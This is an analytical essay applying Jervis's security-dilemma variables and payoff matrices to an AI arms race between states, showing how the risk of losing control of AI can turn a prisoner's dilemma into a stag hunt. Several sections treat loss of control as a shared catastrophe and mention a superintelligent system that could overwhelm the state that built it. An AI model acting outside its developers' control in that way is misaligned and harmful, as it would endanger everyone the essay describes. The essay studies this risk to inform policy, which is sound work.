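# How security-dilemma variables can turn an AI arms race into a stag hunt

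## The stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and Jervis's variables

In international relations, the security dilemma is the problem that what one state does to protect itself often makes other states less secure. They can observe its arms but not its intentions, so they arm in reply, and all of them can end up in a damaging rivalry that none of them wanted. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that the severity of this problem depends on five quantities: how much a state gains by exploiting a rival that holds back, how much it loses when the rival exploits it, how much it benefits from mutual restraint, how much mutual arming harms it, and how likely each side thinks the other is to cooperate.

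States that build advanced AI may face the same problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a widespread belief in the United States that a race with China is already under way. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall and his co-authors, however, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI.

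*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state races whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue instead that it is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. The values of Jervis's variables determine which description fits. The danger of humans losing control of the AI itself, which earlier arms races lacked, affects several of these variables.

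### Two games

Jervis took the stag hunt from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters surrounds a stag. If all of them keep to their posts they catch it and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the others get nothing. Jervis marks each outcome with two letters, a player's own move first, C for cooperating and D for defecting. Every hunter then has the same order of preference:

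CC > DC > DD > CD

In a stag hunt over arms, each side most prefers mutual disarmament, then being armed while the other is disarmed, then an arms competition with a high risk of war, and least of all being disarmed while the other is armed.

Slantchev (2014) assigns numerical payoffs to a two-hunter version of the stag hunt in the university lecture notes *National Security Strategy*. In each cell, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other hunter's.

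| | Other stays with the stag | Other chases a rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| **You stay with the stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You chase a rabbit** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Your best reply is the move that gives you the highest payoff against a given move by the other player. If the other hunter stays with the stag, you get 4 by staying and 3 by leaving, so your best reply is to stay. If he leaves, you get 0 by staying and 2 by leaving, so your best reply is to leave. A pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, when each move is the best reply to the other, so neither player can gain by changing his move alone. The stag hunt has two such equilibria, one where both hunters stay and one where both leave. Both hunters prefer the first, but the second is just as stable once they are in it.

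In the prisoner's dilemma the first two places in the ranking change over:

DC > CC > DD > CD

Slantchev's version of the prisoner's dilemma has two suspects in separate cells. If both keep silent, each serves 10 months. If only one testifies, he goes free and his partner serves 36. If both testify, each serves 15. Testifying saves a suspect 10 months if his partner keeps silent and 21 if his partner testifies, so it is the best reply either way. In the only equilibrium, both testify, and each serves five months more than if both had kept silent.

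In the running example used here, two states must each choose whether to race toward more powerful AI or restrain themselves. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both restrain themselves, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone restrains itself.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival shows restraint and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had shown restraint.

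The payoffs are invented, but a simple model of rivalry produces them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, ψ. Suppose that racing adds one unit of capability and that ψ is 3. A state then gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does, and loses 3 if its rival races. If mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone is worth 4, mutual racing 1, and restraint while the rival races 0. The paper requires only that ψ be greater than zero, which doesn't guarantee the prisoner's dilemma it describes. If ψ is below 1, a state's own progress matters more to it than its rival's, so on this formula alone both states would be better off racing than stopping. Mutual racing leaves both worse off than mutual restraint only if ψ is above 1 or racing also reduces safety.

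### Temptation and fear

Jervis observed that the prisoner's dilemma contains offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect. Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), called them temptation and fear, and both become measurable by subtraction:

- Temptation = DC − CC, what a state gains by racing against a rival that restrains.
- Fear = DD − CD, what a state saves by racing when the rival races.

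Temptation and fear both equal 1 in the running example. Their signs matter first, because the sign of temptation determines the best reply to restraint and the sign of fear determines the best reply to racing. As long as both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, the four combinations of signs give four games.

| | Fear positive | Fear negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Temptation positive** | Prisoner's dilemma: race whatever the rival does | Chicken: race only if the rival gives way |
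| **Temptation negative** | Stag hunt: restrain only if the rival does | Harmony: restrain whatever the rival does |

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed toward each other down the middle of a road. Each wants the other to swerve, but a collision is worse than swerving alone, so the order is DC > CC > CD > DD. It has two equilibria, and in each of them one side gets its way and the other backs down. In harmony nobody needs an agreement. Oye's illustration is a committed free trader who believes that open markets are best for his country whatever other countries do. (He tests for harmony a little differently, by asking whether a player prefers cooperating alone to defecting alone.)

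The proviso about preferring mutual restraint is needed because temptation and fear can both be positive even when a state would rather have both sides race than both hold back. In that case, which Oye calls Deadlock, the two sides have no common interest in restraint. From outside, Deadlock looks the same as a prisoner's dilemma, since both sides race.

Governments sometimes rank outcomes this way on paper. Jervis cites a 1903 memorandum in which W. G. Nicholson, writing for the British army, compared what would happen if only Britain, only Russia, or both built railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson recommended building. He left out the outcome in which neither side built, which Jervis thought strongly biased the analysis. Without CC, nobody could compute temptation, so only fear was left to guide the decision.

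### How much confidence restraint requires

In a stag hunt a state's choice turns on what it expects of the other. Let *p* be the probability, in one state's judgment, that its rival will restrain. The two moves then have these expected payoffs:

Restrain: *p* × CC + (1 − *p*) × CD

Race: *p* × DC + (1 − *p*) × DD

Restraint pays at least as well as racing when

*p* × (CC − DC) ≥ (1 − *p*) × (DD − CD)

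The left side is what the state stands to lose by racing against a restrained rival, weighted by the chance that the rival is restrained. The right side is fear, weighted by the chance that the rival races. Solving for *p* gives the lowest probability at which restraint pays, the critical confidence:

critical confidence = fear ÷ (fear + (CC − DC))

For Slantchev's hunters, fear is 2 and CC − DC is 1, so the critical confidence is 2/3, the same figure he gets by calculating the expected payoffs directly. In a prisoner's dilemma, CC − DC is negative, so the left side of the inequality is always smaller than the right, and restraint is never the better choice, however confident a player is that the other will cooperate.

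Two versions of an arms race in Slantchev's notes show that cooperation can be hard even in a stag hunt. In both, a new weapon costs 5 and the prize in a confrontation is worth 15. If the status quo is worth 0, victory is worth 10, peace 0, an arms race −5 and defeat −15. This is a prisoner's dilemma with temptation and fear both at 10. If the status quo is worth 12, peace is worth 12, victory 10, an arms race 7 and defeat still −15. Temptation falls to −2, which makes the game a stag hunt. But fear rises to 22, because a state in an arms race now keeps most of the value of the status quo, while a state that fails to arm against an armed rival still gets −15. Each state now prefers peace to victory, but should still arm unless it is at least about 92 percent (22/24) confident that the other will not.

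The distances between payoffs, as well as their order, matter to a player in a stag hunt who is unsure of his partner, and hardly any government is sure of its rival. Oye's claim that only the order matters in a game played once holds for deciding which game it is. Slantchev uses a standard way of guessing where unsure players end up, the test of risk dominance devised by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. For each equilibrium, the test multiplies what the two players would each lose by departing alone from it, and the equilibrium with the larger product is the safer choice. For Slantchev's hunters the products are 1 for the stag and 4 for the rabbits, so he expects rabbits. When the two players have the same payoffs, the test amounts to checking whether the critical confidence is above one half.

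Doubt also creates more doubt. A hunter who knows that his partner doubts him has a new reason to expect the partner to leave, and so a new reason to leave first. Jervis makes the same point about voicing suspicions.

### Jervis's levers

Jervis's conditions for making cooperation more likely follow from the payoffs. They are larger gains from mutual cooperation (CC), less harm from being exploited (CD), smaller gains from exploiting the other side (DC), greater harm from mutual defection (DD), and a stronger expectation on each side that the other will cooperate. These changes have different effects, although he presents them as if any of them would do. Here is the running example with one payoff changed at a time.

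| Change | Temptation | Fear | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| CC rises from 3 to 5 | −1 | 1 | Stag hunt, critical confidence 1/2 |
| DC falls from 4 to 2 | −1 | 1 | Stag hunt, critical confidence 1/2 |
| CD rises from 0 to 2 | 1 | −1 | Chicken |
| DD falls from 1 to −1 | 1 | −1 | Chicken |

Temptation depends only on CC and DC, so only changes to those payoffs can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Making exploitation less painful (raising CD) or a mutual race more painful (lowering DD) reduces fear instead. This helps in a stag hunt, where, with CC at 5, raising CD from 0 to 0.5 lowers the critical confidence from 1/2 to 1/3. In a prisoner's dilemma, it moves the game toward Chicken. Jervis warned that when conflict is so destructive that DD is the worst outcome for both sides, each will try to convince the other that it cannot be made to back down,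 by making public commitments and appearing irrational.

Raising a state's expectation that its rival will cooperate doesn't change any payoffs. It helps in a stag hunt by lifting *p* over the threshold, has no effect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and backfires in Chicken, where a state that is surer of its rival's restraint has more reason to race. The methods Jervis mentions include inspection, which gives warning of cheating, and splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side sees how the other behaves before much is at stake.

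Even raising the payoff from mutual cooperation (CC) has a drawback. When cooperation is very valuable, a side that can credibly threaten to end it can extract concessions, as Charles de Gaulle did when he threatened to break up the Common Market unless his partners accepted his terms.

Jervis then turned to two features of military technology. The offense-defense balance is whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Offense-defense differentiation is whether states can distinguish weapons and policies that protect a state from those that threaten others. He combined the two into four possible worlds, from very dangerous to very safe.

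### What states face that hunters do not

Even if every government ranked its outcomes as Rousseau's hunters do, Jervis thought that states would have a harder time, for three reasons.

A state's aims can change. Leaders who are content today may become dissatisfied or lose office to people who want something else, and no government can bind its successors. A state that gives up arms therefore has to trust a rival for years, including its future governments, while a hunter needs to trust his companions only until the stag is caught.

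States also seek control beyond their borders to make themselves safer. A country that depends on imported supplies may try to control the land they come from, and Jervis gives this as part of the reason for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. States seek buffer zones for security too. Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found a new sphere that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept moving further from India. A state that expands for these reasons may want only to preserve the status quo, but its neighbors may still see it as a conqueror.

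The last difficulty is the security dilemma itself. A householder can put bars on his windows without endangering his neighbors. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a fleet, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would put Britain at risk of conquest, while a superior British fleet could never bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis called this half correct. The German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British overlooked how exposed German colonies and trade were to the Royal Navy.

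This difficulty applies to AI with little change. A state may want a powerful AI system to protect its networks or economy, but its rival must consider what else the system could do. The first and second difficulties also apply, because an agreement on AI would have to outlast the leaders who signed it.

### Racing, restraint and loss of control

In an AI arms race, racing means developing more powerful systems quickly, and restraining means holding back, most clearly by halting development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that models a ban on superintelligence, defines racing as continuing development with standard safety measures and pausing as stopping temporarily to make safety as high as possible. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developers' control with catastrophic results. Roussel and colleagues call this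 a public cost because it threatens both the state that built the system and its rival. In the running example, such a catastrophe is worth −10 to each state it reaches.

Modeling the contest as two states with one choice each leaves out a lot. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the world has more than two powers, but defend the simplification because few countries have the computing power and talent that superintelligence would require. This is a fair reason to start with two states, but a weaker reason to trust an agreement between two, because cooperation gets harder as players are added, as Oye explains.

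Policy is also less clear-cut than a choice between two moves. Oye noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had markedly different definitions of what counted as defecting from détente. A government that stopped training its largest AI models but kept building data centers might call that restraint, and its rival might disagree. States are also not single decision-makers. As evidence that China would continue if America stopped, the American Enterprise Institute cited a company's plan, announced by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, to invest more than 53 billion dollars on the way to superintelligence.

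The assumption that states choose only once matters most in the prisoner's dilemma. Jervis and Oye agree that when the game repeats without a known end, states can benefit from cooperating even there, because a state that defects today loses the other side's cooperation tomorrow. Oye added a condition, which he called quite restrictive, that one round must not much change the payoffs of the next. Annual military budgets roughly meet this condition, but a surprise attack does not. A race in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors, a possibility that Rendall and colleagues take seriously, would also fail it, because an early lead would change every later round. If progress is slower and rivals can copy one another, an AI race looks more like annual military budgeting.

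States may not know which game they are in. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) uses a model by Andrew Kydd in which a "benign" state has the preferences of the stag hunt and a "hostile" state has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but not the other's, and trust is the probability it assigns to the other being benign. When a benign state meets a hostile one, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. The *p* in the formula for critical confidence therefore depends both on how likely the rival is to want to exploit restraint and on how likely a benign rival is to be too frightened to restrain itself.

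Harrison Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars use them to explain. Oye turned this warning into a rule of thumb that scholars who see conflict should suspect Deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realize a shared interest. Applied to AI, the rule provides a test that does not require guessing what governments think. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would accept a treaty that reliably bound both sides, because it prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, whereas a government in Deadlock would refuse the treaty even if cheating were impossible.

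## How loss-of-control risk changes the payoffs of racing

The payoffs in the running example describe an ordinary arms race, in which the worst outcome for a state is falling behind. They leave out loss of control, and Rendall and colleagues call any analysis that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete".

### Adding the catastrophe to the payoffs

Let K be the cost of the catastrophe, so that any state it reaches ends up with −K, whatever it had before. Let p1 be the probability that a lone racer causes the catastrophe, and p2 the probability that it happens when both states race. If neither races, there is no such risk, and CC stays at 3. The other three payoffs become weighted averages of the old payoff and the catastrophe:

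DC′ = (1 − p1) × DC − p1 × K

CD′ = (1 − p1) × CD − p1 × K

DD′ = (1 − p2) × DD − p2 × K

Loss-of-control risk differs from the danger of an ordinary weapon. A state that holds back while its rival races bears the same risk as the rival, even though it did nothing to create it.

Temptation is now DC′ − CC:

temptation′ = (DC − CC) − p1 × (DC + K)

The first term is the old gain from racing alone. The second is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by how far the state would fall, from the top payoff to −K. Temptation is negative when

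p1 > (DC − CC) ÷ (DC + K)

In the running example, the gain is 1 and the fall, from 4 to −10, is 14, so the threshold is 1/14, or about 7 percent. Above it, a state that is sure its rival will show restraint does better to do the same, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold doesn't depend on the CD or DD payoffs, so the harm from losing the race doesn't affect whether restraint is the best reply to restraint.

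Fear changes differently:

fear′ = (1 − p2) × DD − (1 − p1) × CD − (p2 − p1) × K

Here K is multiplied only by the difference between the two probabilities, so it drops out if a second racer adds no danger to what the first has already created (p2 = p1). Fear then shrinks slightly, to (1 − p1) × (DD − CD), but stays positive unless catastrophe is certain. A state whose rival is racing therefore still does better by racing too, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe either way.

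### How large the risk has to be

The threshold of 7 percent depends on invented payoffs, and on K above all.

| Value of the catastrophe to each state | Risk at which temptation disappears |
|---|---|
| 0, the same as being the only one to restrain | 25% |
| −10, as in the running example | 7% |
| −100 | 1% |
| −10,000 | 0.01% |

The first row fits the states that some international relations theorists assume, for which no outcome, including human extinction, is worse than being at an adversary's mercy. The last row is closer to the view of the physicist Arthur Compton. As Katzke and Futerman recount in *The Manhattan Trap*, Compton said, when discussing whether the first atomic test might burn off the atmosphere, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

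*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, derives the same threshold in a slightly different way. In its model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence, so CC is 0. A side that wins with a controlled system gets W, and the loser gets −W. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and only the winner's system matters, so p1 and p2 are equal. The threshold is W ÷ (W + K), which is the formula above with CC at 0 and DC at W. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk passes 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

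The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that an agreement to stop could work only if the probability of doom were "well north of 50%". Nuclear powers can build weapons without firing them, he reasoned, but building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a state that held back could not retaliate against a rival that secretly built one and controlled it. The 50 percent figure is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. But Ash's worry about betrayal still matters in a stag hunt, where it determines the critical confidence, meaning how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the critical confidence is 90 percent at a risk of 11 percent and 44 percent at a risk of 20 percent. An agreement is therefore possible in theory just past the threshold, but very fragile.

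*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, also reaches a conditional result, despite its title. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to reducing risk, and one of them is certain to build AGI. Both tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are larger, both may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable, and these two outcomes are the equilibria of a stag hunt.

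### One race, four games

Between them, p1 and p2 can change the signs of both temptation and fear. The table below changes only these two probabilities from the running example. CC is 3 throughout.

| p1 | p2 | DC′ | CD′ | DD′ | Temptation | Fear | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 5% | 3.3 | −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.95 | Prisoner's dilemma |
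| 10% | 10% | 2.6 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.9 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 20% | 3.3 | −0.5 | −1.2 | 0.3 | −0.7 | Chicken |
| 10% | 20% | 2.6 | −1 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | Harmony |

This makes it risky to infer the game from the type of situation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game scenarios, classifies capability races as the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as Chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as the stag hunt. In the table, the same capability race can be any of these three games, depending on how dangerous the players think it is.

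In the stag hunt row, the critical confidence is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69 percent. If both probabilities rise to 20 percent, the critical confidence falls to 31 percent, because temptation becomes more negative while fear barely changes.

Whether the game is a stag hunt or harmony depends on how much danger the second racer adds. It probably adds some, because two projects can fail instead of one and states in a close race have less time to be careful. If only the first reason applies and each project fails independently with probability *p*, two racers cause a catastrophe with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², which is 19 percent when *p* is 10 percent. With the running example's payoffs, the race is then a prisoner's dilemma until *p* reaches 1/14 (7.1 percent), a stag hunt from there to 1/11 (9.1 percent), and harmony above that. If instead the first system to arrive determines the outcome,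 the second adds no danger, and the race is a stag hunt whenever *p* is above 7.1 percent.

The forum post assumes that the first system determines the outcome, so harmony appears only if doom is certain. In a comment, the post's author grants that harmony would cover the whole upper part of the range if a losing side's uncontrolled system could also cause doom. But the independent case may make harmony look easier to reach than it is, because in the running example a state that restrains alone is only one point worse off than in a mutual race. A state that expected far worse from its rival would keep racing at much higher risks.

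Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar sequence in a model where two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to maximum speed, and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely the further ahead that AI is. The paper compares two basic strategies, racing and pacing (moving no faster than safety allows). Only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, both are at intermediate levels, and only pacing is at high levels. These ranges correspond to the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and harmony. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

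In their model, disaster costs a firm only its future profits. They point out that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also counted the harm to everyone else. States have more reason than firms to count it, since their own populations would suffer.

### Chicken and the uses of shared danger

The game in the table becomes Chicken when racing alone is fairly safe and a contested race is not. At a p1 of 5 percent, p2 has to exceed 13.6 percent before fear turns negative. Two independent projects would bring p2 only to 9.75 percent, so the rest of the increase would have to come from haste. This is plausible, because a state racing alone could take its time over safety, while two closely matched states might both cut corners.

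With p1 at 5 percent and p2 at 20 percent, a state gets 3.3 if it races alone, −0.5 if only its rival races and −1.2 if both race. If both hold back, each gets 3, but this isn't an equilibrium because either state could gain 0.3 by racing instead. Trust can therefore encourage racing, since a state does better to race if it is more than 70 percent confident that its rival will hold back.

Jervis expected very costly wars to produce this game. He called the high cost of war a lever for bargaining, because each side can use the other's caution against it, and he saw the same effect in friendly relations. In his account, the Franco-British entente of the nineteenth century collapsed partly because leaders on each side felt free to act against the other's interests, confident that the other needed the relationship too much to destroy it.

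The side that seems less able to stop has the leverage. An AI power could make itself seem less able to stop by signing data center contracts it can't cancel or writing a development target into law. Jervis's list of tactics also includes pretending not to understand the situation. In an AI race, that would mean publicly dismissing the risk of losing control, whatever officials believed in private, since a government that doesn't believe in the danger can't be frightened into holding back. Its rival would have trouble telling whether the disbelief was real.

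It is uncertain how much shared danger leaders will tolerate in such a contest, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests they may tolerate a lot. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), President John F. Kennedy put the chance of the standoff becoming a nuclear war between one in three and even. Both governments went through with the confrontation, though his estimate was several times the 7 percent at which the running example stops being a prisoner's dilemma.

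### The Manhattan Trap

The derivation does not determine how large p1 and K are. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing must also accept that both are large.

The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, one that no other state could resist even with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and ask what else the case requires. They take no position on how likely loss of control is in general.

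K would be large because a system that could overwhelm the armed forces of every great power could also overwhelm those of the state that built it.

They also think p1 would be higher because a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in AI capabilities. To give such an advantage, a system has to outclass rival AI systems as well as armies. Gradual progress would rarely achieve this, because other states could copy it and keep up, or step in if they saw the advantage coming. The leap might happen because AI systems have taken over AI research and are improving one another. Methods of control that worked on weaker systems might then fail, with very little time to find new ones. Racing adds to the danger by moving people and money from control research to capabilities.

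Two more dangers reduce the value of winning even if the winner keeps control of its AI. First, a nuclear-armed rival that saw its deterrent becoming useless might preemptively attack data centers and chip factories with cyber, conventional, or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this danger and find none satisfactory. If the rival doesn't grasp what superintelligence means, there is no race to win. If the project relies on secrecy, the rival will probably notice the data centers. If the rival doesn't attack because it thinks it can win, the race is close, and neither side has a lead it can use to work on safety.

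The last danger is that whoever controlled the system, perhaps a single company or agency, would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. If the United States won, Americans might lose the liberal democracy they had hoped to protect.

The premise raises K and p1 and cuts DC, all of which reduce temptation. But it also increases temptation for a state that wants to dominate, because a larger military advantage makes a safe victory more valuable to that state. If DC in the running example were 10 instead of 4, the threshold would be (10 − 3) ÷ (10 + 10), or 35 percent. A loss-of-control risk that ended the prisoner's dilemma for one state could therefore leave it intact for a more ambitious one. Even if the risk is much higher under the premise, it may not exceed 35 percent.

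The argument also depends heavily on Katzke and Futerman's other assumption, defensive realism, which holds that states want above all to survive. Such a state gains little from supremacy if its rival is holding back, so DC is barely above CC, and a small risk of losing control is enough to reverse the order. It is less clear that the people who want to race think this way. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". (By September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, he was advocating a slower pace of development.) Someone might want superiority only to feel safe, but a rival would find it hard to tell whether that was the motive.

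An advocate of racing could also drop the premise that the winner gains a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that this removes the urgency too. Without a decisive advantage, the winner can't dominate the losers, at least if they act together, and they may eventually catch up. The prize for racing alone and the penalty for falling behind both shrink. The risk of catastrophe would probably shrink too, since slower progress leaves more time to learn how to control the systems. The two halves of the argument therefore count against anyone who believes that the prize is total and the danger small, but they have less force against someone who expects a moderate advantage and a moderate risk and still wants the advantage.

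### Reading their payoff table

Katzke and Futerman sum up their argument in a table of payoffs. It looks like this in print:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, as is usual, a state that restrains alone gets 2 and a state that races alone gets 0. Temptation is then −10 and fear is −1, which makes the game harmony. This contradicts the accompanying text, in which each state does better to race if the other does. The table matches that description only if the first number is the column player's payoff. Then CC is 10, DC is 2, DD is 1 and CD is 0, which is the payoff order of a stag hunt.

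Fear is 1 on this reading, and CC − DC is 8. The critical confidence is

1 ÷ (1 + 8) = 1/9

or about 11 percent. A state would restrain even if it thought its rival almost certain to race. The contrast with the 69 percent in the running example comes almost entirely from how bad it is to race alone. Racing against a restrained rival costs 8 in their table and only 0.4 in the running example at a risk of 10 percent.

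These payoffs require the combined dangers of racing alone to be very large. Suppose that winning with the system under control were worth 12, slightly more than mutual restraint, and that catastrophe were worth −10. Racing alone would then be worth 2 only if the probability of catastrophe, p1, were about 45 percent. Loss of control need not account for all of this, since war and the loss of democracy at home could contribute. Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. The game is still a stag hunt in that case, but the critical confidence approaches 100 percent as the preference weakens.

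They also state that the critical confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This is true if the gap widens because CC rises, or because DD falls while CD stays the same. But a danger that reaches everyone may lower DD and CD together. Subtracting 5 from both in their table widens the gap from 9 to 14, but fear is still 1 and the critical confidence is still 1/9.

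### The case for the prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable because of "the incentive (and the fear that others will act on this incentive)" to race ahead. The risk of a shared catastrophe reliably reduces the incentive but not the fear, and the most formal of the opposing arguments depends on this difference.

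Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, and a failure ruins both. Tan finds that the loss from a failure cancels out of each player's decision because it appears in the player's payoff whether it deploys or waits. Players deploy in a "suicide region", where the expected value of deploying is negative, and this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He concludes that smaller disasters along the way would not slow the race either.

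This is correct for fear, and the formula above gives the same cancellation when p1 and p2 are equal. It doesn't hold for temptation, because a state deciding whether to break mutual restraint is comparing a risk of ruin with no such risk, so K doesn't cancel. Tan distinguishes his model, in which the rival's acceleration is the default, from that of Abraham and colleagues, which describes the choice before a race begins. The dispute is then about whether a race has already begun. In a stag hunt where both sides are already racing, racing is each side's best reply, and a worse catastrophe doesn't change that, so both sides would have to switch to restraint together.

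For K to cancel out of fear, the second racer must also add no danger. If it adds some, fear includes K multiplied by p2 − p1, and a large enough K makes stopping worthwhile even when the rival keeps racing.

The rivalry model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which subtracts ψ times the rival's capability from a state's own, has a different flaw. Catalini, Hui and Wu emphasize relative capability because defeat by a stronger opponent is an immediate risk and misalignment a future one. But temptation and fear don't depend on ψ in their model, so a fiercer rivalry lowers the payoff from mutual racing without strengthening the incentive to race. If CC, DC and K keep their values from the running example, adding the catastrophe ends the prisoner's dilemma at the same 7 percent risk, however fierce the rivalry.

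The payoffs need a separate term for catastrophe. Suppose a disaster destroyed *x* units of capability on each side. Each state's security would change by (ψ − 1) × *x*, which is a gain if ψ is above 1. With ψ at 3, the formula implies that both states would welcome the disaster. No government thinks this way about its own destruction, so the formula can describe a contest for advantage but not one that might end in shared ruin. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect racing to push the alignment of AI with human intentions down to a minimum, and the world into what they call a runaway risk zone, but their payoffs leave out this danger.

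Disbelief in the risk is harder to answer, because the formula uses the probabilities that governments believe. If leaders put p1 at 2 percent, temptation in the running example is 0.72, and they will decide as players in a prisoner's dilemma would, even if the true figure is 20 percent. Donald Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, does not allow for a winner who loses control. However, the forum post reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have given probabilities of doom of 10 percent or more, and that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech. But Amodei and Musk run companies, and mentioning a risk in a speech is far from using an estimate of it to guide policy.

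One state that thinks the risk is low is enough to start a race. Suppose one state puts both probabilities at 10 percent and the other puts both at 2 percent. The second will race whatever the first does. The first would prefer mutual restraint, but it can see that the second will race, and its fear is 0.9, so it races too. Abraham and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that both countries perceive the risks and benefits identically. They nevertheless conclude that incentives will favor acceleration until states can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Rivals with different chances of winning face a similar problem because each has its own threshold.

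Discounting, or giving less weight to later outcomes, also favors the prisoner's dilemma if the gains from racing come first. Suppose a lone racer gets its payoff of 4 at once and any catastrophe comes ten years later, taking the payoff from 4 to −10. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the threshold for p1 rises from 7 percent to about 12 percent. At 20 percent a year, which might suit a leader who thinks mainly about the next election, it is about 44 percent. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, more patient firms can sustain pacing over a wider range of conditions. Tan's cancellation holds at any discount rate, but he cites work by Growiec and Prettner suggesting that people become more impatient as existential risk rises and invest less in reducing it. If governments behave the same way, a rise in p1 would partly undo its own effect.

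Discounting changes the threshold in these figures only because the harm comes later than the gain. If the two arrive together, discounting shrinks both in the same proportion and the threshold stays at 7 percent. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, which would put victory and the greatest danger close together in time. The discounting objection is therefore strongest where AI improves slowly and its harms build up over years, and in that case the prize for racing alone is probably smaller too.

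## The cost of being exploited when the danger is shared

A shared risk of more than 7 percent turns the running example into a stag hunt, but the states may still race because mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues call this situation the "Trust" world, in which each state fears pausing while the other races to a risky victory. They estimate the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, based on surveys of AI researchers. At that risk, a state in the running example should hold back only if it is at least 44 percent confident that its rival will.

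Jervis gave several reasons why a hunter might lack confidence in his companions even when everyone prefers stag. A companion might not understand the situation, might be unable to resist a rabbit, or might doubt someone else in the group. A government in an AI race can have the same worries about a rival. The rival's leaders may not believe that humans could lose control of AI, or they may be unable to hold back their own companies. How much these worries matter depends on what happens to a state that restrains itself when others do not.

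### Vulnerability and the margin of time

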